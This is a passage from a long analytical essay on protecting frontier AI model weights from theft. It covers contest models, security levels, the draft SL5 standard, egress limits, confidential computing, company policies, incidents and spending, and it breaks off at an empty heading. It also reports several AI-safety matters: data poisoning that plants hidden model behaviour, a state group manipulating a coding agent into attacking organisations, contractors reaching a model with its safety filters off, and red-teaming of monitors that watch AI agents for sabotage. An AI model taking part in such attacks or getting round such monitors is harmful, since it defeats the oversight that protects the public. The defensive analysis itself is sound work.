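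An attack stops being worthwhile roughly when an attempt's chance of success falls below its cost divided by the prize. In one of their examples, the prize is $100,000 and an attempt costs $10,000, so the defender has to cut the chance of success to 9.5%. For a $1 million prize, the defender would have to cut it to 1%. The cost of doing this depends on which of Gordon and Loeb's formulas describes the defences. If the starting vulnerability is 50%, *α* is 1 per $10,000 and *β* = 1, then under the formula given earlier deterrence costs about $43,000 for the smaller prize and $493,000 for the larger one, nearly 12 times as much. Under Gordon and Loeb's other standard formula, *v*^(*αz*+1), with the same vulnerability and *α*, each additional $10,000 halves the risk, and the cost rises only from $24,000 to $57,000.

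Defenders would prefer the second world, which is plausible for some of an AI company's security measures but not others. Longer encryption keys make a code much harder to break at little cost, but there is no equally cheap and effective way to secure the loyalty of staff.

Half-measures can be wasteful in this model because they might only turn an easy target into a moderately difficult one and provoke more attempts. In the same $100,000 example, using the formula in which risk halves repeatedly, the best policy is to pay for complete deterrence if the starting vulnerability is below about 80%, and to spend nothing if it is higher. Just below that threshold, deterrence costs around $94,000, far above the 37% ceiling. Ebel and Mitra conclude that the Gordon-Loeb model generally underestimates what a defender needs to spend.

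The contest model, however, assumes an attacker who knows what the secret is worth and stops spending when the expected gain no longer justifies the expense. A government may spend more than this, for prestige or because the operation's budget is already approved. It may also spend less, because it runs out of useful things to buy. In the $100 billion contest, the attacker spends $25 billion, which is 25 times the top of RAND's range for an OC5 operation. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* mentions a reported cost of around $1 billion for Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. If $1 billion is near the practical limit for a single operation, the model overstates how much attackers' spending will rise with the value of the secret, and defence has some chance of catching up.

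Better security may raise the value of the secrets it protects. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that if rivals can easily steal the winner's weights, winning a race to powerful AI brings only a short lead and losing is less of a disaster. Good security would make winning more valuable and losing worse, so both sides might race harder. The author calls this one plausible effect and doesn't claim that it outweighs the benefits of better security.

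### Weakest links and many attackers

The contest model treats defence spending as a single sum, but a company has to divide its budget among many possible routes of attack. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, borrows the engineering distinction between series systems, which fail if any one part fails, and parallel systems, which keep working as long as one part does.

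According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), even the most advanced systems that isolate data inside secure hardware rely on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the model weights if compromised. Suppose there are 36 such components and each independently has a 99% chance of resisting attack. The chance that all of them do is 0.99^36, or about 70%. Raising that to 99% would require each component to be about 99.97% reliable. Brundage, who thinks weights are worth protecting, grants that attackers have many possible ways in and need to succeed only once.

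In the contest, weak links have the same effect as a lower *k*. If a company has to spread its money evenly over ten routes and the thief can put everything into one, the thief faces only a tenth of the company's budget. With $10 billion at stake for each side, *k* drops from 1 to 0.1 and the chance of theft rises from 50% to 91%. The thief may not know which route is weakest, or may also have to spread its effort. *A Tullock-contest-based approach for cyber security investments* (Iliaev, Oren and Segev) analyses the case in which both sides divide their resources among several targets. A company can also improve its odds by making a thief get past several barriers in succession. If three independent barriers each stop half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight gets through.

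Small advantages may also matter more than the simple ratio implies. One can model this by raising both *a* and *kd* to a power, *r*. If *k* is 1 and the thief outspends the company by 20%, the thief wins 55% of the time when *r* is 1 and 67% when *r* is 4. *Equilibria in secure strategies in the Tullock contest* (Iskakov, Iskakov and Zakharov, 2014) starts from the known result that a two-player contest has no stable pair of budgets when *r* is above 2, because at least one side could always do better by changing its spending. If AI security is like this, the figures in the table have no equivalent, and a company could go from fairly safe to very unsafe without much warning.

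A frontier company also has more than one enemy. If five thieves each have an independent 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 67%. Thieves can also choose among companies. Hausken (2006) gives the example of American airports, where screening devices installed in 1973 made hijacking harder and gave terrorists a reason to take hostages in other ways or board planes abroad. Similarly, a laboratory that doubles its security budget may mainly send the thief to a competitor with a similar model. The spending is worthwhile for the laboratory, but a foreign government that wants an American model needs only one, so the country may be no safer until its least protected leading laboratory improves. Companies that depend on one another's security have a further reason to underspend, because each can free-ride on the others' efforts.

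### What happens when both sides keep spending

In the simple contest, multiplying both budgets by ten changes nothing. But Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that in many real conflicts, growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's example from land warfare is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border. Germany went around them in 1940. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because the attacker can go around it. France had left the gap partly because of the cost, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

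They apply the same reasoning to zero-day flaws in software. Suppose a system contains 100 flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. At 90 each, the number falls to nine, and at 100 it is zero. The attacker's advantage grows until each side finds half the flaws, then shrinks as the defender runs out of flaws to find.

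Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Full coverage of any one point must stop an attack there, and a defender that spends enough must be able to cover every point fully. At some lower level of spending, the attacker must be likely to find at least one point where it is well ahead. Finally, the attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at even one point, and nothing otherwise. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition about full coverage, because only so many interceptors can fly around a ship without getting in one another's way. If one interceptor meets each missile and hits it 90% of the time, one missile in ten gets through, so a larger exchange means more hits on the ship.

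This pattern gives AI companies some hope, but the turning point may come very late. Going from 25 remaining flaws to nine is a great improvement for most purposes, but not if a single flaw is enough to reach the weights. Even when each side has found 99 of the 100 flaws, the defender has missed one, and there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found it. The turning point would come sooner if the thief had to combine several flaws in different layers of the system. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also covers a single round with no new flaws, whereas AI companies constantly rewrite their software, so a defender has to find flaws faster than its engineers add them.

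People are even harder to fit into the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that deceive staff for future research, and it isn't clear what full coverage of an employee would mean, since a person who passed every check in January may be in debt by June. A company may do better to reduce the number of people and machines that can reach its secrets, so that it has fewer points to cover.

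## What would it take to stop a leading intelligence service?

RAND assumes that some of a company's defences will fail. At SL5, the security level meant to withstand states' top-priority operations, model weights are protected by eight independent layers, twice as many as at SL4. Each layer has to hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others, since a leading intelligence service probably knows of many software flaws that nobody has fixed. In practice the layers are never fully independent, and one well-placed employee might be able to get past several.

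RAND's 2024 list of SL5 measures is a rough benchmark. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning it into a detailed standard with help from security staff at AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls, or security requirements, in ten families. It takes them from a catalogue that NIST, the US standards agency, maintains for high-security organisations, and adds what an AI company would need.

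| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved programs may run where the weights are |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips must prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Entrances have two interlocking doors |
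| Programme management | 1 | A dedicated team watches for insider threats |
| Personnel security | 3 | The company repeats background checks regularly |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts specify the security features of chips |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Staff inspect hardware for tampering |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Hardware caps the data that can leave |
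| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips refuse to run unsigned code |

Meeting all 43 requirements would not be enough for SL5, because this first draft covers only those that take longest to meet. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security government standards.

### Isolating the weights

The draft requires an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The network contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and every machine that needs direct access to them. Researchers can try out new code elsewhere in the network, but code must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it enters an enclave. Nobody may program interactively inside an enclave, which is a big change from normal practice. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives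 users full access to the weights, and anyone who can read all the weights can copy them.

Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility. Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to one another, and any transfer above an enclave's outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted disks or similar media. These restrictions could rule out training one model across several distant data centres. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and speculate that some forms of training might need only one physical delivery of updates a day.

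An air gap also prevents a company from serving customers. The draft is mainly for a company close to automating its own research, whose best model may be worth more used internally than sold. For companies that want to serve the public, RAND proposed adapting the hardware security module, a sealed device that stores cryptographic keys and can use them to sign messages without revealing them. An AI version would hold the weights, answer queries and allow limited further training, but could not release the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left many design questions open, including how to synchronise weights between devices during training.

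### How the size of the weights helps

A weight file is enormous compared with the text that a model sends to its users. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a data centre in a given time, takes advantage of this difference. If hardware enforces the cap, it slows every theft over the network, even one that uses a flaw the company has never heard of. The delay is:

Time to copy the weights = file size ÷ (compression × rate of unexplained outgoing data)

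"Unexplained" data is traffic that the company can't account for as legitimate answers. Capping this traffic at about 1.3 megabytes a second makes a 10-terabyte file take 90 days to steal. But a thief may be able to shrink the file first by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. That cuts the time to about 23 days, and the model may still work well. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a file is at least ten times smaller than the whole, partly because a fraction of some models might be enough to be dangerous.

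RAND's own cap for SL5 is much tighter, allowing no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network by all routes combined.

| File | Compression | At 1.3 megabytes a second | At 50 gigabytes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terabytes | None | 90 days | Nearly 17 years |
| 10 terabytes | Fourfold | 23 days | About 4 years |
| 10 terabytes | Tenfold | 9 days | 20 months |
| 1.56 terabytes (the size of Kimi K3) | None | 14 days | 31 months |

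A delay of 20 months is useful even if nobody notices the theft. Costs fall threefold each year by the earlier estimate, so by then a rival could match the model for about a sixth of the original price. A delay of nine days helps only if somebody notices the theft and stops it.

The difficulty with capping outgoing data is leaving enough room for legitimate answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) counts about 17 bits for each token of text, so a 600-token answer takes about 1.3 kilobytes. A link of 1.3 megabytes a second could carry about 1,000 such answers a second, while a cap of 50 gigabytes a month would allow about 15 a second. The monthly cap might suit a research laboratory, but not a company with millions of customers.

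Compressing the answers would help. Ordinary compression reduces text to about a third of its original size. A language model can reduce it to about a tenth, because it predicts the next word and gives likelier words shorter codes. The receiver runs the same model to decompress the text. Rinberg and colleagues halved the size again by adapting the model to the subject, and got down to about 3% of the original size by first asking for a shorter version of the answer.

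In a more extreme experiment, a small model asked a large one ten yes-or-no questions and received only the answers. Depending on the test, the small model then corrected between 7% and 72% of the problems it had got wrong and a larger model had got right. But on most tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement seems to have come from working on the problems again. Compressing ordinary answers looks more practical.

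A company can also check its outgoing traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining egress limits, which it says Anthropic already uses, with a system that verifies the model's answers and a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. But the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 were divided on output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

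An egress limit doesn't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building. All copies of the model have to share one limit, since ten data centres with separate allowances would let ten times as much leak. The limit offers little protection for algorithmic insights, which may be only a few lines long, and it can't prevent a rival from training another model on the model's answers. It also doesn't stop an intruder from sabotaging the model or using it where it is. RAND warns that the approach may fail if much smaller models become dangerous.

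### Hiding the weights while they are in use

A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by keeping them in an area of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. In a joint paper on the technique, Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the guarantees it needs, including isolation of the processor and memory, and "attestation", which lets the hardware prove what software it is running.

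Attestation relies on an identity key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. When the chip starts up, it takes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs it with the key. A separate system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved version. If both checks pass, the system sends the encrypted weights, and the chip decrypts them inside the protected area. The approved software runs the model and releases only its answers. An attacker who has taken over the rest of the server should see only encrypted data.

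RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production in 2024. It still has serious gaps. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, explain that current Nvidia chips control which programs may read their memory but leave the weights there unencrypted, so somebody with physical access to the chip might still recover them. All the connected machines have to support the technique, because one that doesn't would break the protection. It also slows responses by roughly 10–20%, and most AI services run without it. (Jain and colleagues are proposing a software defence of their own, so they have some reason to stress these gaps.)

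A survey reported by VentureBeat found that 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. An organisation could count towards the 18% after protecting a single database, so the figure doesn't measure how many AI services use the technology. An industry group that promotes confidential computing helped produce the survey.

Thiergart and colleagues find further problems with today's commercial chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their isolation, and their makers don't claim to protect against physical attack. Current hardware also can't stop a sequence of individually permitted operations from leaking data in combination. The draft standard therefore calls for chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt their links with other chips and detect tampering. Manufacturers have to build these features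 into a chip's design, so an AI company can't add them later.

### Staff, buildings and suppliers

The draft standard requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or the keys protecting them, and two to be present in secure areas at all times. Anyone without the highest level of company clearance needs an escort. Two-person approval forces a spy to recruit two insiders instead of one. If one authorised employee in a hundred secretly worked for a foreign state, about one random pair in 10,000 would consist of two agents. The real protection is weaker, because an intelligence service would try to get its agents paired together.

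Companies would vet their staff using a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, interview those in the most sensitive jobs, and repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months. But a private company has less information and fewer investigative powers than a government, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5. In *Security*, a talk she gave while co-leading the Task Force, Thiergart (2025) called government clearance too slow for the AI industry, where many technical staff are not US citizens. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to a remote site in the desert.

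RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. Limited interfaces reduce this disagreement, because researchers who can run experiments without reading the weights no longer need full access.

The buildings follow US government rules for rooms where officials handle the most secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Phones and wireless devices have to stay outside. Electronic equipment gives off radio signals and draws power in patterns that may reveal what it is processing, so racks in the Weight Enclaves need enough shielding to reduce signals to one ten-billionth of their power (a 100-decibel reduction). RAND's version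 of SL5 adds armed guards and frequent inspections of every device, for example weekly.

A company could do all this and still install equipment that somebody tampered with at the factory. The draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers at each connection between facilities, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. It also requires staff to inspect critical hardware before use and test samples of AI chips. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage companies from buying components from China.

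The draft treats training data as another supply that an enemy could contaminate, for example by adding material that plants a hidden behaviour in the model. It requires outside data to be kept in a separate area until it passes screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### Why running a model is easier to protect than training one

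During training, thousands of chips exchange data so quickly that ordinary security tools may not be able to inspect it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) identifies this as one of the main reasons existing standards fit training centres badly. Another is that the company saves copies of the partly trained model, called "checkpoints", so it can recover from a crash, and a thief could steal any of them. Researchers also change the software as they work, and large amounts of outside data have to come in. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) separately tries to identify where the security of AI data centres falls short.

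Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is simpler than training one. The weights no longer change, the software can stay fixed for long periods, and the questions and answers contain little data. A company can so remove every feature it doesn't need and examine the rest closely.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility designed to stop a leading intelligence service. The facility divides the system into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. Questions could come in through one diode and answers go out through another. For the most important components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. Such proofs are much easier for small, simple components, which is a further reason to leave out unnecessary features.

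In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach, but it now concludes that companies or governments could build these centres today with proven technology. The newer design is feasible largely because it accepts fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use. Detailed design and prototyping have yet to be done, so the claim that it would resist a leading intelligence service is untested.

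Inference is easier to protect only if a company is willing to concentrate it in a few secure buildings. At present it may be more exposed than training. Jain and colleagues point out that companies often run models on rented chips in other firms' data centres and leave the same weights loaded for long periods. A secure inference centre also protects only the copies inside it, so it doesn't help if a spy has already taken the weights from the training centre.

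### What it would cost

The only published price for SL5 facilities is very rough. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal for a US government programme, puts full-scale facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study, would begin with small pilot centres that run models but don't train them. The wider programme would cover hardware, software, personnel, buildings and shared services such as counterintelligence and practice attacks. The government would own the full-scale centres and run them in partnership with companies.

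Epoch AI estimates that even an ordinary AI data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs and a share of the cost of building it. The figure would be $7 billion if the equipment lasted seven years and $13 billion if it lasted three. In Epoch AI's model, each dollar spent on servers adds about 24 cents to the annual cost, so $8.5 billion a year implies an upfront cost of roughly $30 billion.

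So "tens of billions" might buy a single gigawatt data centre with no special security. Nevo doesn't say how large the facilities would be, how many the money would pay for, or how much would go on security. The figure shows that SL5 would be a very large construction project, but not that security would be the expensive part.

Some of the extra costs can be roughly estimated. If confidential computing slowed a company's chips by 10–20% and the company had to buy that much more computing to compensate, the extra cost for a gigawatt data centre would be about $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion a year. RAND calls for a security team of about 100 at SL4, which would cost $50 million a year at $500,000 per person, or about 0.6% of the data centre's annual cost. These estimates exclude the cost of designing new chips and the research time lost to strict rules, and nobody has published a total.

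### What money can't buy quickly

A company can pay for many of these measures now. It can install hardware egress limits, reduce the number of copies of its weights, require two people to approve sensitive operations and hire more guards. If RAND is right about secure inference centres, it can also start building one, although design and construction would take time.

Other measures take several years no matter how much a company spends. Existing data centres are hard to shield, and new chips have to be designed and manufactured. Better vetting may require new laws or a formal arrangement with the government. Reliable screening of training data depends on research that may not succeed. In 2024, SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, citing RAND's study, reported that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place, or until about 2029.

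The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and wants companies to prepare the slow parts in advance so that they can reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft of the standard therefore covers buildings, chips and vetting before measures that are quicker to introduce. A company could then put off the most restrictive rules until its models were valuable enough to justify them. Nevo recommends the same approach, arguing that developing the tools early doesn't in itself slow AI research.

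The preparations may come too late. The Institute for Security and Technology judges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before companies reach SL5. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that the effort was already about three years behind, although she thought it could still succeed. Even a company that had prepared everything would need to decide to move to SL5 at least six months before it had a model worth a top-priority operation. If it waited until the model existed, a spy would have at least six months to copy the weights, and later security improvements could not recover them.

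## How well are AI companies protected now, and who pays?

No outsider knows exactly how hard it would be to steal a leading AI company's secrets. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, enough to stop most opportunistic hackers but not states. Companies have since published a good deal about their security, but it takes care to separate their plans from what they have done.

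### What the companies promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rewritten its promises several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) based on how dangerous a model is. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3 because RAND's security levels are based on who is trying to steal the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company introduced ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its previous model hadn't needed the extra protection, but the company expected that upcoming models might.

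In the same month, the company narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excludes all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, so despite the matching number, ASL-3 requires less than SL3 in this respect.

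Anthropic then completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
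| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research into new security methods, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4 |

Anthropic recommends SL4, the level meant to withstand standard operations by leading intelligence services, but does not promise to reach it. It will publish security goals in a "roadmap" and grade itself on them, but these are "not hard commitments". Its stated reason is that if one careful company stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

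The last row of the table already matters in practice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November Anthropic amended the documents for its planned share sale to warn that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, it amended them again to say that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. By Anthropic's own account, a company in its position should have security at around SL4, but the policy doesn't commit it to reaching that level.

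The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the rewrite leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" about when to release a model. The company promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and cited RAND's view that protection against states would need help from the national security community. A promise that a company can't keep has little value, but dropping it removes some of the pressure to reach SL4, because Anthropic can now miss that level without breaking its word.

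Other American companies also tend not to promise protection against a hostile state. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends about SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but the recommendation is for the industry collectively, for much the same reason as Anthropic's. In August 2025 xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state thief. Meta's February 2025 framework promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires stronger security controls once a model reaches the capability level the company calls "High".

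Three leading Chinese developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have published the weights of top models, so their remaining secrets are unreleased models and any parts of their training recipes they leave out of their papers.

### What is in place, and who has checked

Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 security measures in October 2024 and noted that many were already in use. An employee who needs the model weights has to give a reason, get approval and confirm the request with a physical security device. Access is then temporary and as narrow as possible. Most researchers would work through tools that never expose the weights directly. Laptops run only approved software, and specialists sweep the offices for listening devices. The company also planned to leave fake weight files on its network. Employees would have no reason to open them, so anyone who did would probably be an intruder.

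These are sensible measures, and the two-person approval also appears in the draft SL5 standard. But the list has nothing like that standard's air-gapped network or shielded racks. Anthropic later added limits on outgoing data. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its "moonshot" research projects, which look for unconventional ways to resist the best-resourced attackers, though launching research is a much easier goal to meet than stopping an intelligence service.

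Monitoring has gaps too. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all activity on its sensitive computing clusters. An insider could exploit these gaps.

Anthropic has given outside reviewers access to private material, and they have been willing to disagree with it in public. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Safety Breaches Discovered as Anthropic's New 'Claude Mythos' Model Leaks* describes a three-week exercise in which METR's researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents. They found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since repaired, but none that seriously undermined the company's main conclusions about the risk of sabotage by its models. In a separate review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe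 by automating research, and did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion. Neither exercise tested whether a spy could copy the model weights.

Such a test would be hard to publish in full. Anthropic describes its controls only in general terms because details could help an attacker, a reason that is sound but also convenient for the company. When defences are secret, a customer, an investor or a foreign government can't easily tell whether they are excellent or poor. An independent tester could publish a grade and keep the details private, as financial auditors do, but this requires an agreed standard to test against.

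### Thefts, leaks and near misses

The public record contains thefts of AI secrets, leaks of weights, and break-ins that could have ended worse.

| When | Company | What happened | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nvidia | A loosely organised hacking group called Lapsus$ talked its way in | Source code, information about graphics chips, and 71,000 employees' login details |
| 2022–23 | Google | Engineer Linwei Ding copied files to a personal account | Trade secrets about AI chips and supercomputers |
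| 2023 | OpenAI | An intruder got into the internal messaging system | Details of AI system designs |
| 2023 | Meta | Somebody posted its language model online | Weights |
| Early 2024 | Mistral | Somebody posted one of its models online | Weights |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic | The company accidentally exposed internal information | News of its unreleased model, Claude Mythos |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic | Contractors at outside suppliers obtained an access key | Use of Mythos Preview, but no weights |

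The Nvidia case shows how little a thief may need. Ladish notes that the group behind it had no undisclosed software flaws to exploit and no very advanced tools. They tricked people to get in, then found ways to move through the network. Microsoft and Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, were also victims.

Ding's method was also unsophisticated. According to American prosecutors, he pasted confidential material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google, which has one of the most experienced security teams in the world, took many months to notice. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

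The contractors' case is the most informative recent one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few people at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, then used the models for things outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic closed the route within hours of learning about it, but detection was slow and came from an outside tip. If the contractors had been copying a file rather than using a service, two weeks could have been enough to take a whole model.

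A hostile state doesn't always have to steal a model to use it, either. Anthropic's filing attributes a campaign of September 2025 to a Chinese state-supported group, according to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*. The group manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into attacking about 30 organisations, and succeeded against a small number of them. (The attribution is Anthropic's own.)

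As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a leading company's weights. The two Anthropic incidents of 2026 don't change this, since neither involved weights. Meta and Mistral did lose weights, but in each case the company had given other people access to the model and one of them passed it on.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that no thefts have occurred. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, so the owner may never notice. An owner who does notice may keep quiet. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion that spring, but the public learned of it from the *New York Times* more than a year later. Ladish points out that leaked records of the US National Security Agency include lists of its targets, most of which never appear in public accounts of hacking. If other intelligence services are similar, most of their successes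 are unknown too.

A little probability shows how much the silence is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a theft has happened, as judged before looking at the news, and *q* the chance that a theft would have become public by now. After hearing nothing, the probability of a theft is:

*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that *p* is 50%. If four in five thefts become public, silence lowers the probability to 17%. If only one in ten does, silence lowers it only to 47%, so it is very weak evidence. Thefts by criminals are probably closer to the first case, because criminals would want to sell the weights or demand a ransom. A theft by a spy service that runs the stolen model on a few dozen chips in a secure building is closer to the second. The lack of reported thefts is therefore some reassurance about ordinary thieves but very little about states.

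### What companies spend

AI companies spend enormous sums on computing, and more of this spending is becoming public. Rijo reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million. One of the main causes was $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $121 billion of this is for Google's cloud.

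The staff numbers available for security are old. Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team in 2022 was two people, both part-time. By early 2024 it had a few dozen people and planned to double soon. If it has since reached 100, the size RAND recommends for SL4, it costs roughly $50 million a year by the earlier estimate. Anthropic spent that much on short-term computing every 22 hours.

This comparison somewhat understates what the company spends on protection. Much of its hardware belongs to cloud providers such as Google, whose prices already include guards, locks and their own security engineers. The staff numbers also don't include security software, secure chips or the time that researchers lose to access rules. A company could spend several times its security payroll on protection, but even ten times as much would be only 2.5% of the cost of a full year of the short-term computing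 at the third-quarter rate.

Serious protection against states would cost far more. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he warned that he had no carefully calibrated estimate. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $15.5 billion, excluding a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, so a third would be around $5.2 billion a quarter, or more than $20 billion a year. That is probably much too high for a company as large as Anthropic is now, because the guess dates from when AI companies were far smaller, and many security costs don't grow in proportion to a company's size. A secure building needs roughly the same number of guards whether the chips inside it cost $1 billion or $10 billion.

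The cost looks more manageable if it is closer to the "tens of billions" that Nevo proposed for secure national facilities. A one-off $30 billion would be about 3% of Anthropic's commitments. The company could probably raise that much if it had to, but it would be choosing to spend it on physical security and vetting when it is already paying extra for chips because it can't get enough of them.

### Why companies spend too little

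Because a company bears only part of the loss from a theft, its own interests justify less security than the nation's do. Ladish thinks ordinary commercial incentives might take a company to SL3, and some companies to SL4, because the weights are valuable property and no company wants to be responsible for arming a terrorist. He thinks these incentives are very unlikely to produce SL5.

Competition makes this worse. A company that spends a third of its budget on security has two-thirds left for things like chips and researchers. A rival that spends a twentieth has 95% left, which is over 40% more. The careful company may then fall behind. If it does, the more valuable secrets will belong to the rival, which protects them badly, and the country will have got very little security from the careful company's spending.

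Each company might be willing to spend more on security if it knew that the others would do the same. Anthropic has tried to build on this by committing to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. The recommendations also allow companies under a credible common safety regime to stop treating one another as threats to their weights. But companies keep the details of their security secret, so each would find it hard to tell whether the others were complying. Each would also gain from cheating a little, so a third party would have to check. Anthropic says that the recommendations would probably work best if outside bodies judged every frontier developer's safety case, either under national law or, in the shorter run, through voluntary standards.

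A company's legal form can also reduce the conflict between profit and the public interest. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors have to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the "responsible development" of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. These arrangements make it easier for directors to defend a large security budget to stockholders who would prefer profits, but they don't require directors to approve one, and they have no effect on competitors with ordinary boards.

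Selling shares may slightly strengthen a company's incentive to invest in security. American law requires companies to warn investors about serious risks, and Anthropic's filing describes its weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage, according to Zhou. After a theft, the directors would find it embarrassing, and possibly expensive, to explain why they had spent so little on preventing a risk they had disclosed. But stockholders would be compensated only for the fall in the company's value, so the incentive still leaves out the harm to everyone else.

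### What governments have done

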